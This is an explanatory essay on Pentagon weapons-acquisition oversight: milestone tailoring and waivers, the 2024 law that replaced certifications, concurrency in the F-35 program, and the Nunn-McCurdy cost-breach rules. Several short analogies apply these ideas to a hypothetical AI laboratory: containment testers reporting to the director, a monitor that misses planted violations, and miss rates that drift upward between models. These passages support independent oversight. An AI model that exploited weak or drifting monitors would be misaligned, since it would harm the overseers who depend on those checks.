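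The case for closeness to the program is strongest for trade-offs, where detailed knowledge helps, and much weaker for the evidence. An Assistant Secretary of the Navy could make a sound decision about a Navy missile if the cost estimate, technical assessment and test results came from people whom neither the Navy nor the program could overrule. Testers can still work with engineers early, and GAO has recommended that the department involve testers in acquisition strategies. They remain independent as long as neither the Navy nor the program can reassign them or rewrite their findings.

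Since 2016, authority over milestone decisions has moved to officials closer to the program. The 2025 strategy also gives portfolio executives authority over testing staff, and Hegseth's cuts left fewer outsiders to check their work. Any one of these changes might be defensible without the others.

A national laboratory that builds advanced AI would face the same choice. Its director probably understands the next model better than any outside official, and also has the most to gain from training it. If the testers who try to break out of the laboratory's closed network report to the director, an outside official who signs every approval could still depend on the laboratory's own account of whether the network is safe.

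## Tailoring, waivers and approval with criteria unmet

Suppose the Navy's missile reaches Milestone B with a seeker that has only ever worked on a laboratory bench. The fleet wants the missile soon, and the money is in this year's budget. The milestone decision authority can still let the program through in any of three ways:

- tailor the process, by dropping or reshaping the step that would have exposed the problem
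- waive the requirement, by recording that it applies to the missile but that the missile need not meet it
- approve the missile with the requirement unmet, on the grounds that the risk is acceptable.

The choice affects what someone checking the decision later can learn from the record. A waiver identifies the standard that the program missed. Tailoring records the agreed process but no missed standard, because the standard no longer applied. Approval with criteria unmet may leave no record of the problem, so that from outside it looks the same as approval of a program that was ready.

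### Tailoring a step away

DoD's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the rulebook for programs like the missile, tells milestone decision authorities to fit the process to the product. Under the November 2021 version, they decide what each phase contains, when reviews happen, how much the reviews cover and how senior the decision-maker must be. They are supposed to base these decisions on the weapon's complexity, risk, security and urgency. The department amended the parent instruction, which sets its general policy on tailoring, in April 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

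The department wants programs to start from an empty list of documents, an approach DAU's *Tailoring Guidance* calls "tailoring in." The program manager proposes which documents the program will write, and the milestone decision authority approves the proposal in an acquisition decision memorandum. Neither can set aside a statutory requirement unless the statute allows it. The Navy could therefore drop the missile's plan for numbering parts if only department policy required it, but it could not drop the independent technical risk assessment, which a statute requires.

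Officials can also use tailoring to remove a whole gate. At the Materiel Development Decision, the milestone decision authority chooses a program's starting phase and first milestone, so a missile built from existing parts might skip Milestone A. For ships and spacecraft, the authority can combine Milestones B and C. The first ship of a class costs too much to use only for tests, so the Navy tests it and then puts it into service. The combined milestone commits money to development and initial production together, although the authority can add decision points for later ships.

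GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) examined 23 major programs that the Defense Department had approved for full development between October 2000 and December 2004, excluding ships, space systems and missile defense. Almost 80 percent had gone through no earlier decision review, and senior officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense confirmed that this was common practice. An earlier review could have checked whether the programs' requirements matched the available technology and money.

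The case for tailoring is still good. A process that suits a new fighter is a poor fit for a program that will only ever build four satellites, and a low-risk upgrade shouldn't need two years of documents. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, reviewed its own acquisition research and found that tailored approaches were one of four recurring solutions. In a RAND study, *Tailoring the acquisition process in the U.S. Department of Defense*, McKernan, Drezner and Sollinger (2015) noted that policy allows and even encourages program managers to customize reviews, but that doing so seemed harder in practice than the guidance suggests. Their evidence was anecdotal. They reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the Secretary's office and at RAND, but could not establish how much tailoring programs did.

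Most programs in GAO's sample had skipped a milestone, yet programs struggled to tailor their paperwork. One likely reason is that many documents belong to a particular office, which can object if a program drops them, and the tailoring guidance tells milestone decision authorities to coordinate with those offices. Skipping Milestone A, by contrast, needs one senior official's agreement and saves time for nearly everyone involved in the program. If this explanation is right, tailoring tends to remove the steps with the fewest defenders, which aren't necessarily the least useful ones.

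### Approving a program with immature technology

The policy that applied to the 23 programs GAO reviewed directed them to mature their critical technologies before full development. Of the 18 programs for which GAO had data, 13 started development with at least one critical technology still immature. Only two of those 13 had more than three-quarters of their critical technologies mature.

GAO also studied nine of the programs more closely, and seven had won approval even though their own managers reported technology below the suggested standard. The seven included the Future Combat System, the Army's plan for a linked family of vehicles, drones and sensors; the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35; and the Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft, later the P-8A patrol aircraft.

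| Program | Critical technologies mature at approval | Growth in estimated development cost by December 2005 | Delay to first capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat System | 19% | 48% | 48 months |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 25% | 30% | 23 months |
| Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft | None | 0% | None |

The decision memoranda barely explained these approvals. The Joint Strike Fighter memorandum didn't address the immature technologies at all. The Future Combat System memorandum gave no reason for accepting so many immature technologies, but it ordered an updated review 18 months later. For the maritime aircraft, the official acknowledged the problem, approved the program and told the Navy to carry out plans for maturing the technology during development.

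An official in the Secretary's office told GAO that the office generally accepted immature technology if the program had a plan to mature it by the design review partway through development. GAO concluded that officials were accepting plans in place of demonstrated knowledge.

A plan may be good enough for a missile's seeker. If the plan fails, the Navy loses time and money, but it can still fix the seeker or cancel the missile before any sailor depends on it. Accepting a plan from the national laboratory that wants to train a larger AI model would be much riskier. If the laboratory's monitoring software catches only 70 percent of planted violations and the director promises a better version halfway through the training run, the model would gain new abilities under the weak monitor for the first half of the run.

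### Whether early approval leads to overruns

By December 2005, ten of GAO's 23 programs were expected to exceed their development cost estimates by more than 30 percent or make their first delivery at least a year late. Estimated development costs for all 23 had risen from about $83 billion to over $106 billion. Most of the other programs were less than halfway through development, so the absence of large overruns or long delays was weak evidence that they would avoid them. One of these was the maritime aircraft, which was on budget and on schedule even though none of its critical technologies had been mature at the start.

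In the RAND study *Extreme Cost Growth*, Lorell, Leonard and Doll (2015) examined six Air Force programs whose costs had grown enormously and judged that none had been ready for Milestone B. Five had immature technology and parts that were hard to integrate. Many had adopted optimistic cost estimates, and the officials who approved them had not used the more realistic independent estimates that were available.

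Four of the six programs were also unready for production at Milestone C. They had either received that approval too early or gone through a combined Milestone B and C before their designs were stable enough. Combining the milestones is the same kind of tailoring that the department's rulebook allows for ships and spacecraft.

These researchers had picked programs that had gone badly, so they could not tell whether successful programs had started in the same condition. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta 2017) therefore compared the six with four Air Force programs whose costs had grown little. The low-growth programs had few of the same problems, with the possible exception of a group of communications satellites. The Congressional Research Service cites this comparison in its list of possible causes of cost overruns.

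The comparison supports the view that premature approval raises costs, but does not prove it. The six troubled programs tended to be much larger and more complex than the other four, and all but one of the low-growth programs had smaller development budgets at Milestone B. Large, difficult programs are more likely to reach the gate with immature technology, and they might overrun even if an official made them wait. The researchers also knew how each program had turned out when they judged whether it had been ready. Ten programs are too few to separate these explanations.

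The finding about cost estimates is harder to explain away, because the better estimates existed at the time. Choosing one might not have made the weapons cheaper, but the officials would have known more about what they were approving.

### Certify or waive

In 2006 GAO recommended that the department require programs to meet specific criteria at each major decision, and require officials to explain their decisions in writing. The department partly agreed, pointing to a law Congress had passed that January, which required the milestone decision authority to certify certain conditions before approving a program at Milestone B. All of GAO's 23 programs had passed the gate before this law existed, so we can't tell from their record whether certification worked.

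Congress rewrote the rule several times. Until 2008 it listed ten certifications, and the official could waive nine of them, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. By the Code's 2016 edition, the official had to certify that the program had "a high likelihood of accomplishing its intended mission" and that its technology had worked in a relevant environment. The official had to base the second certification on an independent review, and also had to make fourteen written determinations on subjects such as affordability, funding and the cost of support.

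The same official could waive almost any of these requirements at the time of approval if the department would otherwise be "unable to meet critical national security objectives". The official had to send the waiver and the reasons for it to the defense committees within 30 days, and could not delegate either the certification or the waiver.

In 2009 Congress made waivers more burdensome. The official had to review a waived program at least once a year until it met every condition. Until then, any budget request or performance report on the program had to state "prominently and clearly" that it had not fully satisfied the certification requirements. If the Navy's missile had received a waiver, members of Congress would have read about its unproven seeker in each budget request for the program.

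Congress loosened the annual review slightly at the end of 2011, exempting certain programs that had gone through a critical cost breach. The exemption applied if meeting the waived condition had become impractical and the official had dealt with the underlying problem in some other way. This was sensible, since nobody can hold an early design review for an aircraft already in production, but it also meant that a program could continue without ever meeting the condition.

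The national security test was demanding as written, but the official who applied it was also the one who wanted to approve the program. After 2016 that was usually the acquisition chief of the service buying the weapon. Nobody outside the department had to agree to the waiver, and Congress learned of it afterwards. The budget label gave the official a reason to make the program fix its seeker, but it may also have given the official a reason to certify a doubtful seeker to avoid the label.

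The certification let the official decide what counted as a "relevant environment". As GAO described the department's readiness scale, a laboratory could qualify. GAO wanted programs to prove their technology in the environment where troops would use it.

### What Congress changed in December 2024

Section 807 of Public Law 118-159, enacted on 23 December 2024, replaced the certifications with a list of factors. Under the U.S. Code, an official may not grant Milestone B approval until he or she "confirms the following factors were considered". The condition about technology survived almost word for word, but the official now confirms that it was considered instead of certifying that it was met.

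| | Before December 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology proven in a relevant environment | Official certifies it, after an independent review | Official confirms having considered it |
| High likelihood of accomplishing the mission | Official certifies it | Not on the list |
| A listed condition is not met | Official refuses, or grants a waiver and tells Congress why | Official may approve without a waiver |
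| Technologies not yet proven | Official lists them in a report to Congress within 15 days | Committees can ask for the information |
| Budget documents | Must identify programs with waivers | No label |
| Delegation | Official must certify or waive in person | No rule in this section |

Under the old law, an official who knew that the missile's seeker had not worked in a relevant environment had to refuse approval, grant a waiver or sign a false certification. Under the new law, the official no longer has to choose among these, and the written record of the decision need not state which factors the missile failed to satisfy or why that was acceptable.

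The committees also no longer receive some information automatically. The earlier 15-day report had to identify critical technologies that had not yet worked in a relevant environment and give both the service's cost estimate and the independent one. A committee must now ask for these details, and its busy staff may not know to ask.

The new law is stricter in one respect, because it contains no waiver for the three broad conditions the official must "ensure". An official who cannot honestly call the production plans sound has no lawful way around that condition. But soundness is a matter of judgment, which makes it harder for others to check than the earlier certification that the technology had worked.

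There was a reasonable argument for dropping at least some of the certifications. The old list required the official to determine that the costs of operating and supporting the weapon were reasonable and "have been accurately estimated", which nobody can know for a ship that will serve for 40 years. An official who has to sign several such statements may start to treat all of them as formalities, including the one about whether the technology works. Congress turned both the forecasts and the test results into factors to consider, though it could have kept the certifications about facts that testers can establish, such as whether the seeker found its target in flight.

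### Fewer rules or firmer ones

Senator Roger Wicker's FoRGED Act, first introduced in December 2024, proposed repealing a large number of acquisition statutes. Congress did not go that far with Milestone B, dropping only one factor in December 2025. The White House welcomed that year's defense act, saying the procurement system would now emphasize speed (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies*).

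Supporters of repeal can point out that tailoring doesn't extend to requirements set by statute. If one makes no sense for a particular missile, the official generally can't drop it unless the law includes a waiver, and Congress has now removed the waiver for Milestone B. Repeal would let the official keep the steps that help and be accountable for the result.

They can also point to the history. GAO counted roughly 11 revisions of the department's acquisition policy between 1971 and 2005, along with many new laws. Large development programs that began in the 1970s cost about 30 percent more than the department first estimated, and overruns were similar in the following decades. If decades of rules didn't control costs, removing some of them might do little harm.

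GAO drew the opposite lesson from the same record. The department's policy already called for programs to mature their technology first, but GAO thought the rules had failed because they lacked specific criteria and any means of enforcement. The RAND case studies fit this explanation fairly well, since a realistic cost estimate had often been available and no rule obliged anyone to use it. They also fit the less hopeful explanation that officials who badly want a weapon will find a way past almost any rule. Certification lasted for 18 years, and comparing programs that passed Milestone B before and after 2006 would help separate these explanations, provided the comparison allowed for the programs' size and difficulty.

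CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, argues that Congress and the department should stop "reforming" the acquisition process and reorganizing its offices, because each new round gets in the way of the ordinary work that produces good weapons. That work includes sound contracts, realistic schedules and cost estimates, and frequent case-by-case decisions about whether to give up some capability for speed. This is a fair warning both to those who want to restore the certification rule and to those who want to repeal what is left. But realistic estimates help only if the official acts on them, and several of the Air Force programs had realistic estimates but went ahead on optimistic ones.

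GAO's 2006 proposal would have let officials approve an unready program. For each unmet criterion, the official would have had to explain in writing why the shortfall was acceptable and set out a plan, with a deadline, for meeting it. The missile could still have gone ahead with its unproven seeker, but the Navy would have had to say when the seeker would work. The current Milestone B section requires neither the explanation nor the deadline.

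## Building before testing is finished

Weapons often go into production while they are still being developed and tested, which the Pentagon calls concurrency. If an official approves the Navy's missile at Milestone B with an unproven seeker, for example, the factory may start building the missile before testers have shown that the seeker works.

Some overlap between testing and production is hard to avoid, because operational testers need missiles from the small yearly batches of low-rate production before anyone can approve full-rate production. The overlap becomes a problem when the tests run late. Suppose the Navy orders 100 missiles and expects to finish testing within a year, but the tests take three. A gap in orders would idle the factory, so the Navy buys 200 more missiles in the second year and 300 in the third. Then testers find that the seeker loses its target in heavy rain. Engineers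 design a new part, the factory changes its production line, and technicians open each of the 600 finished missiles to replace the old part.

By the time the milestone decision authority considers full-rate production, the Navy owns 600 missiles, suppliers have hired workers, and an ally may have placed an order. The official can still legally refuse, but refusing would do far more damage than it would have two years earlier.

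### What it costs to refuse

Potential losses grow quickly when the Air Force buys aircraft before testing ends. In a hypothetical fighter program, each aircraft costs $100 million, testing ends six years after the first order, and a wing defect costs $10 million per aircraft to repair. If the Air Force cancels the program, it cannot use the aircraft it has bought and must pay suppliers to end their contracts.

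| Air Force stops after | Aircraft bought | Money spent on them | Payments to end contracts | Total cost of stopping | Cost of repairing them instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Year 3 | 60 | $6 billion | $0.8 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Year 6 | 240 | $24 billion | $3 billion | $27 billion | $2.4 billion |

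The money already spent on the aircraft shouldn't count, because it is gone whatever the official decides, but the aircraft still matter. After year 6, the Air Force can get 240 working fighters for $2.4 billion in repairs, whereas after year 1 repairs would get it only ten. Even an official who ignores past spending therefore has more to lose by refusing in year 6, although the design is no better. If nobody knows how to repair the defect, the official will also be under pressure to call it minor.

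### How the F-35 reached full-rate production

The F-35, built mainly by Lockheed Martin, is a stealth fighter with versions for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. It is the Defense Department's most expensive weapon program. Development began in October 2001 under a plan that GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) describes as "highly concurrent", meaning that production would overlap with development and testing. Low-rate production started in 2007 "with almost the entire seven-year flight test program remaining", according to a GAO warning quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not the Right JSF Answer*. GAO wanted the department to slow production until testing caught up, and the department disagreed.

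GAO tracked how many aircraft the department planned to buy before testing ended. The 2006 figure counts planned purchases through the end of initial operational testing, and the others count them through the end of development flight testing.

| Report | Aircraft to be bought before testing ended | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 424 | more than $49 billion |
| GAO, 2010 | up to 307 | $58.2 billion |
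| GAO, 2012 | 365 | $69 billion |
| GAO, 2013 | 289 | $57.8 billion |

These numbers would have been far higher if the department had kept to its early plans. In 2002 it expected to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017, but by 2012 it had cut that to 365. Budget decisions had reduced the overlap between production and testing years before the full-rate gate.

By 2012 the program had completed about 21 percent of its development flight testing and had verified only 4 percent of what the sensors and combat software had to do. Ground tests had already found cracks in the airframe. The program had to modify one wing part that had cracked on all 63 aircraft in the first four production lots, and Air Force aircraft needed the change before they reached 574 flight hours.

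GAO put the cost of correcting deficiencies in those 63 aircraft at $373 million, or about $6 million each. That was less than 4 percent of the $10.4 billion the production contracts were then expected to cost, so retrofits alone did not ruin the program. The program office expected retrofit costs to continue, in declining amounts, through the tenth lot. The overlap also delayed deliveries and pilot training. The government and Lockheed disagreed over who should pay for future retrofits, which held up negotiations on the fifth lot until they agreed to split the known costs equally.

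Some problems were found too late to fix at an acceptable cost. Lockheed discovered in 2008 that the F-35's cooling system needed more air pressure from the engine than planned, and in 2013 it asked for a design change. Program officials refused because the engine design was already complete and verified, and they accepted extra engine wear instead. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) attributes a $38 billion increase in the estimated lifetime cost mostly to that wear. Although the officials cited finished design work rather than the number of aircraft already built, the case still shows how a known problem can become permanent.

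In late 2011, a panel of five acquisition experts spent two weeks reviewing the overlap for the department. The department had ordered 58 aircraft and planned to order another 485 before testing ended, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The panel recommended holding orders at 30 aircraft, excluding foreign sales, until Lockheed showed that the design was mature.

The department had started production early because it expected the early aircraft to need only modest rework. The panel's report, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?*, found that testers were still discovering problems "at a rate more typical of early design experience". The department then cut 179 aircraft from its plans for fiscal years 2013 to 2017, its third reduction in three years. Production slowed but continued. Stopping would also have been awkward abroad, because eight other countries were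 partners in the program and Japan seemed about to order 40 aircraft when the panel's report leaked.

At a later U.S. Senate hearing, one senator said that the "extreme overlap" had guaranteed a unit cost much higher than the $69 million originally planned. The senator also blamed the program's reliance on its prime contractor to provide oversight.

The Department of Defense originally planned to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in 2012, but moved the decision to 2013, then 2016, then 2019. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) found that the department intended to make the decision in October 2019 with some critical deficiencies unresolved, although under its own policy programs should generally resolve them first. Program officials thought it reasonable to fix some of them during production.

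The program missed that date too, largely because it had not finished a simulator that testers needed for combat scenarios too complex to stage with real aircraft. The program certified the simulator in September 2023 and then ran the last 64 test scenarios. Meanwhile, the department kept buying aircraft. In 2022 it was acquiring up to 152 a year, according to a GAO report quoted by Defense One (2022), while production was still officially "low-rate".

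William LaPlante, then the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, approved full-rate production of the F-35 on 12 March 2024. By then the program had delivered more than 990 aircraft to American and foreign customers, and GAO noted that the factory had already been working at or near full rate for several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the decision "in some ways moot", though it did let the program negotiate multiyear contracts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* (2024) announced the decision as Milestone C as well, although under the current rules that milestone allows low-rate production to begin.

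This gate stayed in force the whole time. By law, the Pentagon's testing office must report on a major program before the department makes a final decision to go beyond low-rate production, and LaPlante had the office's classified report from the month before. But the reporting rule doesn't limit how many aircraft the department can buy before that decision.

The same problem recurred with the F-35's latest upgrade, Block 4. The upgrade depends on new computer hardware and software that Lockheed was supposed to start delivering in aircraft in July 2023. The software was unstable, and some test pilots had to restart their radar in flight. The Defense Department refused to accept aircraft until the new equipment was installed and stable, but Lockheed kept building them at the contracted rate and parked them at its production facilities. The new processors were also scarce, so workers moved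 eight sets of hardware from one aircraft to the next to keep the assembly line going.

Rosenberg (2024) reported that LaPlante approved full-rate production while deliveries were still suspended. The department had refused deliveries for about a year, but parking space was running short, so the program office then planned to accept aircraft with an early version of the software that added none of the planned new capabilities. In testimony to Congress that spring, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) called the overlap of development and production Block 4's "most critical challenge".

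### The case for starting early

Concurrency can be a sensible choice if waiting is dangerous, because a weapon that arrives a year earlier with a known fault may be more useful than a perfect one that arrives too late. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that until the 1960s the United States seldom used concurrency in peacetime. It was used mainly in wars and emergencies, for weapons such as the atomic bomb and the missiles that followed the Soviet Sputnik satellite. By 1988 concurrency was common in peacetime too. Virtually every major program that had recently entered full development had some, and Glass classed 13 of the 31 programs he surveyed as highly concurrent.

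Programs also have industrial reasons to start building before testing is finished. Navy and Defense Department acquisition officials interviewed for *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009) said that idle design and production teams lose skilled people and sometimes special tools. Restarting the line then means hiring and training again. Waiting for more tests can also add risk, because parts may become obsolete during a long delay and engineers then have to replace a tested component with an unproven one.

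Early production lets the manufacturer learn how to build the weapon. In 2012 Lockheed said that the F-35's cost had fallen by more than 46 percent since an early production lot, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Answers Critics Of F-35 Program* (2012). This was the contractor's own figure, and the department's estimate of the average procurement cost over the whole program had nearly doubled since 2001, before adjusting for inflation. But prices normally fall as workers gain experience, and some of that saving would have come later if production had started later.

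Other motives have less to do with defense. Glass noted that managers may want to see a weapon delivered before they change jobs, and that contractors benefit once the government commits production money. Birchler and colleagues added that planners sometimes underestimate the risk. The 2011 panel found something similar about the F-35.

Starting production before testing is finished has sometimes worked. Officials approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the program met its most critical performance and deployment goals in the 1960s without significant cost increases or delays. Glass also mentions the Polaris submarine, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter, which others have cited as successes.

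Officials can also stop a program after production has begun. The Army started buying its DIVAD anti-aircraft gun well before testing was finished, and the tests then raised doubts about the gun, especially at long range. The program ended in August 1985, after the Army had bought 146 guns. The loss was painful, but the Army had no foreign customers on anything like the F-35's scale.

### Whether overlap predicts cost growth

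If concurrency were as harmful as its critics believe, programs with more of it should overrun more. The link turns out to be weak.

Glass examined 14 weapons that entered full development in the 1970s. He measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time that would remain after officials approved initial production. If a program planned twelve months of testing and officials approved production after three, its concurrency was 75 percent.

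| Concurrency | Programs | Average unit cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of planned program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| Medium (33% to 66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

Programs with more concurrency tended to have more cost growth, but concurrency accounted for almost none of the differences in delay. Its correlation with cost growth was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect, so it accounted for about 14 percent of the differences in cost growth.

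With only 14 programs, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The high group's average also depends heavily on one program, the Copperhead artillery shell, which ended up costing more than five times its original estimate per unit. Without it, the group's average falls to 208 percent, below the medium group's, although the correlation across the remaining programs drops only slightly.

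Birchler and colleagues studied 28 programs using a different measure of overlap, the share of research and development money authorized in the same years as production money. They found no consistent relationship between cost growth and either planned or actual overlap. In one comparison, programs that planned little overlap did worse than those that planned a lot. An earlier review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, also found no correlation in 62 programs from 1940 to 1977, but it didn't publish enough data for Glass to check.

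These results are good evidence against a simple rule that more overlap means a bigger overrun, but weaker evidence that overlap is harmless. Glass and Birchler et al. both left out programs that ended early, so a failure like DIVAD could not affect their results. Officials may also choose overlap for designs they already trust, which would hide some of the harm. And the budget measure counts research on a future version of an aircraft as overlap with the current one, even if the two are barely related.

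Neither study examined whether overlap makes officials less willing to refuse full-rate production. A program could stay on budget and still reach the gate with so many units built that refusal was unrealistic. To find out, researchers would need to compare how officials responded to similar test failures in programs that had bought few units and in programs that had bought many.

### What the law requires

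Pentagon policy on concurrency has gone back and forth. The department encouraged it in the 1960s, then adopted a "fly before buy" policy in 1969 after trouble with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programs. In 1977 the Defense Science Board recommended more overlap again because weapons were taking longer than ever to arrive.

Congress discourages concurrency but does not ban it. The U.S. Code, as amended through 2021, defines concurrency as "the combination or overlap of program phases or activities". A provision that Congress passed in 2015 requires the acquisition strategy for a major program to identify the main sources of risk before full development, initial production and full-rate production. Its purpose is to improve decisions and "appropriately minimize and manage program concurrency". The provision sets no limit on concurrency and gives no way to measure it. A separate section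 requires the program to state its cost and schedule again, in a baseline, before full-rate production.

A program office could satisfy the 2015 rule by admitting that its plan has a lot of overlap and describing how it will manage the risk. It also has reasons to accept the overlap. GAO's June 2026 report on acquisition, quoted by The Cipher Brief, says the current budget process rewards "starting fast" and spending money quickly so that another program doesn't get it.

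Glass suggested a more demanding approach in 1988. The department would measure concurrency the same way for every major program and, for the most urgent and heavily overlapping ones, also prepare a second plan with as little overlap as possible. For the Navy's missile, the official could then see that starting production early might save, say, eighteen months but put 600 missiles at risk of a retrofit. Comparing the two plans would be most useful before the first order, while the Navy could still choose the slower one without throwing anything away.

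## How the Nunn-McCurdy cost-breach rule works

Milestone reviews come before the Pentagon commits money, while the Nunn-McCurdy Act applies afterwards, when redesigns, retrofits or a poor original estimate have pushed up a weapon's price. The act sets two limits on how far a major program's cost per unit may rise, and passing either is called a Nunn-McCurdy breach. The department must report a breach of the lower limit to Congress. After a breach of the higher limit, the Secretary of Defense must either end the program or sign a certification defending it.

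The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) traces the law to overruns early in the Reagan administration, on weapons such as the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. Representative McCurdy expected the law to work mainly through publicity. He reasoned that if senior officials feared a bad reaction from Congress, the public or the White House budget office, they would have to ask whether the weapon was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, compared reporting an overrun afterwards to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

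### Two measures of unit cost

The law uses two averages:

- **Program acquisition unit cost** is the cost of development, procurement and any military construction, divided by all the units in the program.
- **Procurement unit cost** is the cost of procurement alone, divided by the number of units procured.

For the Navy's 3,000 missiles, the procurement unit cost is $2 million. The program acquisition unit cost is $2.5 million because it also includes a share of the $1.5 billion development cost.

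The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* sets the same thresholds for both measures:

| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

A program breaches if either measure passes either threshold. The department calculates growth in constant dollars, so general inflation doesn't count.

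The two measures can give very different answers when the size of an order changes. Suppose the Air Force plans to buy 100 bombers, then cuts the order to 50:

| | Original plan | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $10 billion | $10 billion | none |
| Procurement | $20 billion | $11 billion | −45% |
| Program acquisition unit cost | $300 million | $420 million | +40% |
| Procurement unit cost | $200 million | $220 million | +10% |

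This is a critical breach, although the Air Force will spend $9 billion less in total and each bomber costs only 10 percent more to buy. Most of the growth in unit cost comes from spreading the same development cost over half as many aircraft.

Something similar happened to the Small Diameter Bomb. The Defense Department cut its order from 24,000 bombs to 12,600 because it expected to use fewer of them. The purchase price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program acquisition unit cost rose by 17 percent, a significant breach.

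A larger order can hide a real problem in the same way. If the bomber's development cost doubled to $20 billion while the Air Force doubled its order to 200 at the same unit price, the program acquisition unit cost would still be $300 million. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) suggested watching development costs separately, since they don't depend on how many units the department buys.

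### Why the law uses two baselines

Since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006, cost growth over the original baseline has also counted toward a breach. Suppose a satellite has an original baseline of $100 million, the department revises it to $140 million after a redesign, and the cost then reaches $155 million. The cost is 11 percent over the current baseline, which is not a breach, but 55 percent over the original one, which is now a critical breach.

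In the cost reports for 2005, the first to use the new rule, GAO found that 13 of 17 breaches were against the original baseline. According to the Defense Department, 11 programs that previously had no breach now had a significant one.

The original baseline dates from just before full development or from the program's formal start, whichever is later, so cost growth before then doesn't count. The department can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. It can revise the current baseline in more situations, such as a milestone review, the start of full-rate production or a fully funded restructuring. Department policy forbids revisions meant to avoid a breach.

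Revising a baseline still lets a program's costs grow further before a critical breach. A satellite program that keeps its baseline of $100 million has a critical breach at $125 million. If the department revises the baseline to $120 million, costs can reach $149 million without a critical breach, though the program will have to report significant breaches. If the program then has a critical breach at $155 million and the department adopts that figure as the new original baseline, the next critical breach comes at about $194 million, nearly twice the first estimate.

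The national laboratory's safety standards could drift in the same way. If its monitors missed 2 percent of planted violations in the first approved model, 2.4 percent in the second and 2.9 percent in the third, each increase might look tolerable compared with the previous model. But an official comparing the third model with the first would see that the miss rate had risen by almost half.

### From a rising estimate to a report

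A program manager sends a unit cost report to the service acquisition executive within 30 days after each quarter ends. A manager who has reasonable cause to suspect a breach must report it immediately. The executive then decides whether a breach has occurred. If the executive finds a breach and the secretary of the military department agrees, the secretary must notify Congress within 45 days after the quarter ends, or within 45 days of a report made mid-quarter, according to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces federal law.

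The department must also send Congress a Selected Acquisition Report, which is the only other requirement for a significant breach. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* lists 17 items the report must cover, including the reasons for the cost increase, the plan to control costs and the names of the officers responsible.

Everyone who makes the initial determination works for the service that wants the weapon. In September 2010, the department reported a significant breach in a program to destroy chemical weapons. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, asked the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation to review it, and that office found that the breach was critical. Without that review, the program would not have faced the questions that follow a critical breach.

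After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense has 60 days from the due date of the Selected Acquisition Report to certify the program. That due date can be well after the breach. Suppose the missile's cost passes the threshold between January and March. The program manager reports it by 30 April, and the Navy notifies Congress by 15 May. If the Selected Acquisition Report covers the quarter that ends in June, it is due in mid-August and the certification is due in mid-October.

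The limit is about 195 days after the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred. The Congressional Research Service calculated that it was 97 days under the 1983 rules. The whole process could take 255 days from when the program manager first suspects a breach, or somewhat longer around the annual budget. Some analysts complain that the process often spans two budget cycles, so Congress may have to fund a program before it knows whether the Secretary will keep it.

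If the department fails to submit a required report or certification, it cannot commit research, procurement or construction money to a major contract for the program. The freeze ends once Congress has had the missing documents for 30 days of continuous session. This pressures the department to submit the documents but doesn't give Congress a vote on them.

### The five findings

A critical breach first requires a root-cause analysis, which explains why the cost grew. The Secretary, in consultation with the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, must then estimate

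- the cost of finishing the program as planned
- the cost of finishing it with reasonably modified requirements
- the rough cost of any reasonable alternative
- how much money the department would have to take from other programs.

The U.S. Code then says that the Secretary "shall terminate the program" unless he or she certifies five things to Congress:

1. The program is essential to national security.
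2. No alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost.
3. The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation has found the new cost estimates reasonable.
4. The program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management structure is adequate to control unit cost.

A report must accompany the certification, with the root-cause analysis and the basis for each finding.

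Congress made termination the default in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. Earlier versions of the law also called for a certification, but members were concerned that programs with chronic overruns kept going without anyone telling Congress why. The act also added most of the consequences for programs that survive. Somebody now has to defend the program in writing and change it, so reporting an overrun and carrying on as before is no longer an option.

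But the Secretary, who can overcome the presumption, runs the department that is building the weapon. Only the third finding has to come from someone else, the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who works for the Secretary. That finding also concerns the new cost estimate, so a program whose cost has doubled can satisfy it if the doubled estimate is realistic.

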